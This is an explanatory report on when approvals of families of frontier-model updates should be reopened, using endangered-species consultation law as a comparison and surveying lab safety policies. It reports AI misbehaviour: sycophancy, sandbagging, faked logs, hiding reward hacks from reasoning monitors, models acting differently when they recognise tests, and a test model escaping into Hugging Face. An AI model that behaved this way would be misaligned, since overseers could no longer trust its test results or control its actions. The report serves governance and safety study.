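# When a safety case for a family of model updates must be reopened

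## Safety cases, model updates and the endangered-species comparison

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use within a stated scope. Engineers have written them for decades for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Since about 2024, governments and AI companies have been interested in writing them for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A nuclear plant changes little from year to year, but AI companies constantly retrain, patch and re-equip their models, and after each change somebody has to check whether the old argument still holds.

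One option is to review every version of a model from scratch. Another is a family approval, a single decision by a lab's own governance body or a regulator that lets future updates ship without a new full review as long as they stay within stated limits. A family approval needs reopening conditions, which are events or measurements, fixed in advance, that force a new evaluation. United States endangered-species law has long dealt with a similar problem. Federal wildlife officials review whole programmes of activity before they begin, and the regulations list the events that reopen a finished review.

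### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out the version of the proposal that much later work builds on. It divides a safety case into four parts. Objectives are the requirements that define "safe enough". Evidence is the test results, expert judgements and records that a developer has gathered. Arguments connect the evidence to the objectives. Scope defines the system, safeguards, users and period of time that the case covers. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer should presume the system unsafe until the argument is persuasive. Besides listing the tests that the model passed, the developer has to explain why passing them means that the risk is acceptable.

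The worked sketch concerns a model with a trillion parameters, trained with 10^26 arithmetic operations and open to anyone with a free online account, while a second AI monitors for misuse and alerts staff. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event killing 1,000 people or more below one in ten million. The sketch uses an "inability argument", which holds that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. Experts identify the capabilities a model would need, and evaluators and outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) find that this model lacks them. Because those tests measure only today's model, the sketch includes a buffer for a year of improvement in prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it work in steps and use tools) and for further training using about 10% of the original compute. Past that buffer, the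 developer must write a new safety case.

Buhl and colleagues offer this sketch as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sound, but it shows how an update can break an assumption. The sketch sets the training buffer at 10^25 operations. If the lab fine-tuned the model on virology protocols using a hundredth of that, the update would be well within the buffer but could still teach the model what the argument assumes it doesn't know. If the lab swapped the monitoring AI for a cheaper one, it would remove one of the safeguards in the scope without training the main model. A compute buffer is a stand-in for general growth in capability, so it does little to catch small changes that undermine a specific assumption.

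For this reason, Buhl and colleagues want the scope to list which changes the case covers and which would require an updated case. They also suggest triggers for an update, such as a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) or a significant enhancement after release. Developers have been vaguer. Under Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The passage doesn't specify what would make an update necessary or who would decide.

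The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In established practice, which in Britain dates back to the nuclear industry in 1965, engineers begin a safety case with the design and maintain it until the system is decommissioned. AI developers mostly begin theirs after training, and argue that the model is safe because testers could not find anything wrong with it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing it by firing birds at it is one step among many.

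The charge is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who call the safety case a living document and sketch how to maintain it before and after release, as Feakins and colleagues partly acknowledge. But it matters more for a family approval than for a single release. Tests on a finished checkpoint, meaning one saved version of a model's weights, are evidence about that checkpoint, so a case built only on them gives very little support to a version that does not exist yet. Evidence about how the lab filters its training data, chooses its training methods and controls its releases can carry over to the next version, provided the lab makes that version the same way.

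AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those available then, because the science of measuring and reducing the risks was not developed enough.

### Kinds of update, and the wish for one approval

An update is any change to a deployed system. Some updates change the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. These include a new checkpoint, retraining on fresh data, and fine-tuning, which is a shorter round of training for a particular purpose. Many updates don't change the weights. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists changes to prompt templates, to tool schemas (descriptions of the tools a model has and how to call them), to the rules for what the model stores in memory, and to the documents it can search. A lab can also change the filters and monitors around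 a model, or the conditions of use, for instance by opening a product to the public that was previously limited to vetted businesses.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) does not treat updates that leave the weights unchanged as minor. It says that retraining, new scaffolding and new tools can each alter the risk and invalidate evidence from a fixed version. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that memory, tool policies and workflows can alter behaviour even when the weights stay the same. Evaluators should therefore test the whole configuration that users will meet, and should not skip a check just because the model is the same.

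All these changes come in steps, and a family approval depends on that. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes current practice, in which a lab trains a model, freezes it, evaluates it and deploys it, and the evaluation stays valid until the next discrete update. A model that kept learning from its users would have no frozen version for the evaluation to cover. According to the article, frontier models are still some way from continual learning at scale. One of its suggested remedies is a limit on how far a model may drift from its evaluated state before re-evaluation starts automatically, which is effectively a reopening condition.

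A lab would want one approval for many updates partly to save effort and partly to release improvements sooner. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer has to do the risk management that a good safety case presupposes, then document it and shape it into an explicit argument. Templates reduce the effort of documenting and arguing. Repeating all of this work for every prompt change would make little sense, and staff required to do so would soon find reasons not to call a change an update. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* concedes that strict release gates delay useful improvements, and proposes stricter gates for systems with high-impact tools and looser ones for read-only assistants.

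The most persuasive reason is the quick safety fix. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presents a patch for fine-tuned models with public weights that needs no further training. It is intended for organisations that cannot repeat the full safety training because of the compute required, the delay to release or a secret fine-tuning recipe. A lab that learns of a serious jailbreak wants a fix like this within days, and a review lasting months would leave the vulnerability open. But a patch is still an update and may have unintended effects. For high-assurance decisions, the paper pairs its patch with measurement, which seems the right requirement for a fast fix.

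No US regulator has publicly granted a family approval for a frontier model. Existing arrangements cover one model at a time or the company as a whole. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (May 2026) reported agreements that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, evaluate models from five labs before public release. An executive order in June called for a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, as the law firm Taft noted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

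The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an advocacy piece, argues that practice has gone beyond that text. On June 12 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI held GPT-5.6 to a limited preview at the government's request, and on July 8 the administration was reported to have cleared a broad launch. Even if the piece is right, each decision concerned particular models, and none is known to have covered later versions in advance. The testing framework that the White House finalised in August might deal with updates, but the administration had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) on September 10.

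Newer measures apply at the company level. Six firms signed a joint commitment on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported on September 30 in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. State laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union and China have their own regimes, so an answer based on American rules does not necessarily apply there.

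### Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects animals and plants that the government has listed as endangered or threatened. Under Section 7, a federal agency that carries out, funds or permits an activity (the action agency) must ensure that the activity is not likely to jeopardise a listed species or damage its critical habitat, the areas that the government has designated for the species' conservation. In doing so, the agency must consult the Services (the US Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service).

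*Interagency Cooperation* (eCFR, 1986) sets out the procedure in federal regulations. Suppose an agency plans to permit dredging in a river that holds a listed sturgeon. It first asks whether the dredging may affect the fish. If it concludes that harm is unlikely and the Service agrees in writing, no formal consultation is needed. Otherwise formal consultation begins. The agency supplies a description of the work and the best data available, and the Service considers the effects of the dredging along with everything else already affecting the fish. The Service then issues a biological opinion, a written finding on whether the work is likely to jeopardise the species or damage its critical habitat. If it is, the opinion must include workable alternatives where any exist. The agency then decides whether and how to go ahead. A programmatic consultation can cover many similar projects, or a plan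 for later ones.

Dredging may kill some sturgeon without endangering the species. In law, "take" means killing, capturing or harming an animal, and it is incidental when it results from a lawful activity but isn't the activity's purpose. The Service therefore attaches an incidental take statement, which sets the expected amount of take, measures to reduce it and duties to report it. Where counting animals is impractical, the statement may use a surrogate, such as the area of riverbed disturbed. The Service must then explain the causal link between the surrogate and the take, and set a clear standard for when the dredging has exceeded the limit. Take that complies with the statement's terms is lawful. If take exceeds the limit, the agency must reopen the consultation immediately.

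That reopening is called reinitiation. Excess take is one of four grounds for it; the others concern new information, changes to the activity, and newly protected species or habitat.

### The comparison and its limits

The roles carry over to AI like this:

| Endangered-species law | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Action agency | The lab, and within it the team that wants to ship |
| The Services | The reviewer: an internal governance body, an outside auditor or a regulator |
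| Programme of activity | The model family: present and future versions under one safety case |
| Listed species and critical habitat | The people and things that the safety case's objectives protect |
| Data that the agency submits | The safety case and its evaluation results |
| Biological opinion | The reviewer's written finding on the safety case |
| Incidental take statement | A stated limit on tolerated failures, such as the share of harmful requests that get a useful answer |
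| Reinitiation | Reopening the safety case |

Some of these pairs match only loosely. The Services are separate from the agency that wants to dredge, while a lab's governance body is part of the same company as the team that wants to release the update. An incidental take statement protects the agency from legal liability for the harm it covers, but a lab's internal approval gives the lab no such protection. "Baseline" in the regulations means the condition of the species without the proposed activity, whereas the approved baseline of a model family is the version whose evaluations supported the approval.

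The comparison is weakest on what a review must consider. Lists of endangered species are public, and an agency can ask the Service which listed species may live near a project. The Service has 30 days to reply. No lab can request a similar list of the hazards in its next model. Feakins and colleagues observe that it is still unclear which hazardous events a frontier safety case should cover, or who should decide. The listing of a new species works well as a ground for reopening a wildlife review, but it has no obvious AI equivalent until somebody is responsible for announcing that safety cases must cover a new hazard.

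The mismatch in timing is plainer. Formal consultation takes up to 90 days, the opinion may take 45 more, and extensions are possible. Labs can ship updates within days or weeks, and one that shipped weekly would release 19 in those 135 days. The eCFR text allows two faster routes. In an emergency, an agency may consult informally and complete the formal steps once the emergency is under control. The two sides may also agree on an expedited timetable, which the regulations consider likely to suit actions whose main purpose is to help a species. An urgent safety patch resembles both situations. But an AI lab would need a faster route most weeks, so it could usefully borrow the law's list of reopening events but would need a different timetable.

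The last weakness is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Sturgeon are hard to count, but they do not learn the purpose of a survey. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives a hypothetical case in which a coding assistant that keeps learning in use comes to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of evaluators, and answers them more cautiously than it answers ordinary users. Every measured failure rate would then be too low, and a limit modelled on the take statement would appear to hold while real failures exceeded it. More tests of the same kind would not help. The article suggests that checks inside the network might show whether the mechanisms behind refusal have survived an update, but the tools for this are not yet mature.

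## How small updates have changed model behaviour

A family approval depends on the lab being able to tell a minor update from a major one before release. In the best-documented failure to do so, OpenAI expected an update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it, but began withdrawing it within four days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI improves the models in ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

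An update to GPT‑4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave an early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If that is right, a reviewer who assessed the changes one at a time could have approved all of them and still released a sycophantic model.

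Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations showed no cause for concern, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small share of them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while and was researching emotional reliance, but none of its deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. It launched the update because of the user data and later called that the wrong decision.

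The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of feedback the update had just trained the model on. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would do well in both training and the test. A favourable result is therefore weaker evidence for a safety case when the update has optimised what the test measures.

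The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. That night they reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. Because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, even a few days exposed many people to the update.

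An approval written that spring for a family of updates would probably not have stopped this one. The safety evaluations that OpenAI could use to block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for problems such as hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches. Afterwards it promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch and to add sycophancy tests.

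### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Sycophancy was related to what OpenAI had changed, but fine-tuning can also alter behaviour that has little to do with the training task. In one version of this, which researchers call emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task starts to give harmful or hostile answers to a much wider range of questions. The same model may still answer other questions normally.

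Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, examined whether that unevenness comes from the training process, the original model or the data. They tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task, but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. A lab therefore can't assume that a gentler schedule will remove the problem, though this result comes from only one task.

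They also compared the models' activations, the internal numbers that a network computes as it processes text, before and after the fine-tuning. The shift on the training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with the shift on the evaluation prompts, which is consistent with the idea that training on the narrow task changes something the model uses much more widely. Activations from before the fine-tuning could also predict the detailed pattern of alignment scores after it, so labs might one day use them to choose which questions to ask about a planned update. In practice, a test confined to the task in the fine-tuning data would miss the damage, and a short list of other questions might miss it too.

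### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it, or have another AI read it, to check whether the model is about to do something it shouldn't. One thing they look for is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the grading to get a high score without doing the task. For example, a coding model might edit the tests so that its broken program passes.

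*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, or hacks, to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage hacks, but the model could also avoid it by no longer mentioning them. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. Over the same period, the share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

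If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would fall from 89 to 80. A team that only counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

Google found this by re-examining an existing run, which was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run from after Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. That one misdirected training signal made the reasoning a much worse guide to what the model did.

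### Differences between checkpoints

Safety properties can also change during ordinary training, without any accident. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines earlier checkpoints of o3, a reasoning model, to find out why the released version occasionally remarked that a task looked like an alignment test. The behaviour had grown during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. This stage included no alignment tasks, but over its course the share of alignment-test samples in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

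The later training, which included alignment training, had mixed effects. OpenAI compared a late checkpoint from the capabilities stage with the deployed model. It looked at misaligned actions and at "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about how the task might be graded or monitored.

| Test | Metagaming: late capabilities checkpoint | Metagaming: deployed model | Misaligned actions: late capabilities checkpoint | Misaligned actions: deployed model |
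|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log falsification: under pressure, does the model fake records? | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging: does it underperform when a high score has an unwelcome consequence? | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The same stretch of training almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour but made another, sandbagging, about six times as common. An average over both tests would have shown a large improvement. The rise in sandbagging also threatens the "inability argument" described earlier, because a model's low scores on dangerous-capability tests don't support that argument if it sometimes fails them on purpose.

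The model stopped faking logs, but OpenAI could not yet tell whether it had done so for the right reasons or had learned not to write down its reasoning about the test. Because the change came from a substantial part of o3's training, it is better evidence that checkpoints differ than that small updates are dangerous.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. Its persistence helps it solve difficult, open-ended problems but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed because of how long the model worked. OpenAI suspended access, then used the failures to build new evaluations and add monitoring. A model can fail more often on longer tasks without becoming worse at each step. If it has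 a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something harmful at each step, it has about a 1% chance of doing so in a task of ten steps and a 63% chance in a task of a thousand.

Nobody can yet reliably predict which training changes will make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes, which may eventually help. Until then, labs have to test the checkpoint they intend to release.

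### Newer models and test recognition

Testing each checkpoint helps only if models behave in tests roughly as they do in use. Newer models recognise tests more often, and they don't always say so. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, against 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A lab that relied on these disclosures would have thought that the newer model recognised tests less often.

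Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5, according to the trade outlet Forkast. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may mention them less often. The figures for Opus 4.6 show that the second explanation is possible, but not whether it applies to GPT-5.6.

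The trend extends beyond American labs. Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts in a few months. A safety case that doesn't account for test recognition could therefore go out of date while a family approval is still in force.

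Recognising a test matters if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is more divided. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card reporting that misaligned behaviour rose moderately when Anthropic suppressed one of the internal patterns that represent test awareness in a Claude model. Suppressing other patterns had much smaller effects. This suggests that the model's ordinary test results made it look somewhat safer than it was.

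A small experiment found a marked difference between two neighbouring versions of one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
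|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The update looks like an improvement either way, but by 46 percentage points with the line that labels the test and only 23 without it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and tried the line in only one environment, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The result still matters for a family approval, because the same test can measure the old version fairly and make the new one look better than it is, which makes comparing them misleading.

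*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports contrary results from OpenAI. The paper compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect objective lowered that rate.

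The two findings may be compatible. peralice's line mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which hints at the objective as well as announcing a test. In that case, it would matter most whether a model has correctly guessed what the evaluators want, and a wrong guess could make a safe model look unsafe. An update could then trigger a needless review as easily as escape a necessary one. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment and with adversarial audits, and explains where each approach falls short.

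### Updates that did no harm, or helped

Training often leaves scores on safety tests unchanged or improves them. During o3's capabilities training, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but showed no significant net change on one test of whether a model hides power-seeking answers from a review board. OpenAI also asked that model some of the standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment and found no misaligned answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause the broad misalignment that some narrow fine-tuning does.

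Training aimed at safety can greatly reduce measured misbehaviour. After OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against deception before acting, deceptive behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure…* The same study found that recognising a test caused the models to misbehave less, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. More recently, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

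peralice's wider results for Fable 5.2 are a reason for both optimism and care. Its cheating rate was close to zero in almost every environment of a benchmark still under development, and averaged about 10%, against about 30% for the next-best model. But in some of the remaining cases the model had described its solution with numbers that differed from those in its code. On first reading, peralice had taken those cases for errors by the grader. The improvement was apparently large, and a quick check would still have overstated it.

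The failures above are not a sound basis for estimating the risk of a typical update, because labs and researchers write up surprises and rarely publish papers about uneventful prompt changes. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its two accounts describe withdrawing one update. That doesn't prove the others were harmless, since the company had no deployment test for sycophancy during that time. But it suggests that most of the effort of fully reviewing every update would go to changes that cause no visible trouble.

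### What broke, and whether compute would have shown it

An update can undermine a safety case in four ways. It can add a capability that the case depends on the model lacking. It can change a disposition, meaning what the model tends to do with its abilities. It can weaken a safeguard, such as a monitor or filter. Or it can invalidate a measurement, so that a test no longer indicates how the model behaves in use.

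Compute is the easiest part of an update to measure, and the sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses it to limit further training. None of the accounts above includes the compute used for its update, so the last column below is a judgement about whether such a limit would have triggered a review.

| Case | What broke | Would compute alone have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Disposition: sycophancy | Probably not; OpenAI treated it as a subtle update |
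| Narrow fine-tuning | Disposition: harmful answers outside the training task | Very unlikely; such training is usually tiny beside the original run |
| Google's penalty on reasoning | Safeguard: written reasoning revealed fewer of the hacks; disposition also worsened | No; a comparable run without the penalty did not show the drop in mentions |
| o3's capabilities training | Measurement: more recognition of alignment tests | Possibly, as this was a major training stage |
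| Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | Measurement: a label changed the test result much more | Unknown |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Capability: persistence created new opportunities for failure | Possibly, if the extra training was large |

Training compute is most useful as a guide to an update's effects when a lab has trained a model for much longer, which is also when a new capability is most likely. It is a poor guide to changes in dispositions and safeguards, which depend more on the content of the training than the amount. Google's two runs are the clearest example, because the important difference between them was what the penalty could detect. Changing a system prompt uses no training compute, yet OpenAI's Sunday-night edit altered ChatGPT's behaviour enough to reduce much of the harm from a bad update. An edit with that much effect could presumably cause harm too.

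A broken measurement is the hardest of the four to deal with because it can hide the other three. The GPT-4o problem became obvious within a weekend because users could see the flattery. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could pass every scheduled check, and its developers might get no such warning.

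## What current rules require when a model is updated

Anthropic and OpenAI once used compute triggers to decide when to evaluate a model again. Both now rely more on judging whether a model has become significantly more capable or more dangerous. The newer wording can cover changes that a compute count would miss, but someone at the lab has to notice the change and decide that it is big enough to require another evaluation.

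The virology fine-tune imagined earlier is a hard case for comparing the rules. Suppose the lab has already released the original model after a full evaluation, then uses a thousandth of the original compute to fine-tune it for customers in drug research. The new version scores the same on general benchmarks, but it can now guide a novice through pathogen-making steps that the old version got wrong. The lab did not intend this, and nobody has tested for it yet.

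### Compute and calendar triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and its changelog lists the older triggers. Under version 2, from October 2024, Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other post-training improvements. Version 1 set this period at three months. Effective compute is computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, so a lab that doubled both would reach the fourfold trigger. In an early version of its Preparedness Framework, quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI set a lower threshold, promising evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs".

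The virology fine-tune would fall far short of either figure. If algorithms stayed equally efficient, the lab could run about 1,000 fine-tunes of that size before total compute reached twice the original amount, and about 3,000 before it reached four times. The calendar trigger would eventually require an assessment of the new version regardless of what the lab had taught it, but that could happen six months after release.

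Short intervals also have drawbacks. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once completed its evaluations three days after the three-month limit, and says the delay let its teams refine their elicitation (the work of getting a model to show its full ability). It says that it moved to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, and that the three-month cycle had pushed teams to evaluate often at the expense of more comprehensive testing and better methods. This is plausible, but the change also doubled the time a new skill could go unexamined. A lab could avoid some of that trade-off by running a few inexpensive tests often and the full set less often.

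Anthropic also gave up on a fixed safety buffer. Version 1 called for evaluations with a sixfold margin of compute, meant to ensure that a model wouldn't reach a dangerous capability before the next round of tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues relies on a similar buffer. Anyone who wants to base approval of a family of updates on such a buffer should first explain how they would justify its size.

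### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, replaced the old assessment cycle with Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, in effect from July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. Each covers some internal models and all models publicly deployed on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. Risk Reports do not accompany each release, unlike system cards, in which labs describe a new model and its tests.

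An updated model enters the next Risk Report if it is still in use on the date chosen for that report. A public version that Anthropic released and replaced between two such dates could miss both reports. The policy partly closes this gap by requiring each report to discuss decisions made between reports to deploy certain internal models, but it has no similar requirement for public models.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model for which it has already published an analysis of the relevant risks. Those risks are chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misalignment in high-stakes settings. The second is when it finds that an internally deployed model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well above those of the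 models already analysed. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish.

It is unclear whether the virology fine-tune would count. The new version is more capable than the old one if "more capable" refers to ability in each dangerous domain, but not if it refers to general ability. The policy doesn't specify which, though its comparison with all previously analysed models makes the general reading quite natural. If the lab used the new version only internally, the second trigger would not apply, because it doesn't cover biological weapons. The 30 days also run from Anthropic's own determination, so the period doesn't begin until a team has run the test.

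The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. Outside review is required only in some circumstances.

The policy also takes a first step towards approving models as a family. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". A footnote to its industry-wide recommendations suggests that a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. Neither passage explains what would exclude a later model from the group.

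Its rule on safeguards is more useful for updates. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits to keeping its practice in line with the description or to tracking and reporting noteworthy departures, usually in a later report. Replacing a monitor with a cheaper one would fall under this rule even if the model had not changed. But the public might not hear of the change for months.

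### OpenAI's framework and its rewrite

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs how the company handles severe risks, covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly significant increases in capability. It also covers changes in deployment conditions that make earlier reports on a model no longer applicable. The virology fine-tune fits the first case well. But a lab finds an unexpected increase by testing for it, and it has the least reason to test an update it expects to be minor. OpenAI, for example, expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle.

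In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two reasons. OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

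That is a serious problem for any rule that begins with a lab's estimate of capability. If the estimate is too low, the lab doesn't apply the precaution that might have corrected it. OpenAI responded by requiring the monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model. The monitoring uses roughly 20% more compute. Staff still have to estimate capability, but only roughly, and they no longer have to decide whether each new training run is worrying enough to monitor.

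On September 28, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that such a case can yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. The requirement would apply before the lab had a new checkpoint to evaluate, early enough to change how it trains the model.

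OpenAI's guidelines also include something close to a condition for reopening a safety case. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, reports that if staff find a new problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a security vulnerability, a plan to pause all affected runs must start immediately. Each senior leader who reviews a safety case can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice and expected to revise them in the following weeks.

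These guidelines might not cover the virology fine-tune, because labs often fine-tune by training a model to imitate example answers, which isn't reinforcement learning. The wording wouldn't cover new tools or system prompts either. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers more stages of a model's development and use, with separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A scheme like this can require new checks when more people are about to use a model, even if its weights have not changed.

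### Google DeepMind

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for a risk assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model get a further assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The capability criterion fits the virology fine-tune better than Anthropic's wording does, because one meaningful new capability is enough, even if the model doesn't improve overall. But Google still has to discover the capability, and it has wide discretion in deciding whether the capability is "meaningful".

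Several labs combine regular evaluation with judgement in this way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that leading developers' policies typically schedule evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. An evaluation after deployment could detect the virology skill, but customers would already have access to it.

### "Substantially modified" models in state law

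California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which gives the text of the law, counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. This total doesn't measure the importance of a particular update. A harmless fine-tune of 10^24 operations would push a model trained with 9.95 × 10^25 over the threshold, and a lab could add a dangerous skill to a model already above it without changing the model's status under the compute threshold.

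A developer of a covered model must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to describe in its published framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified.

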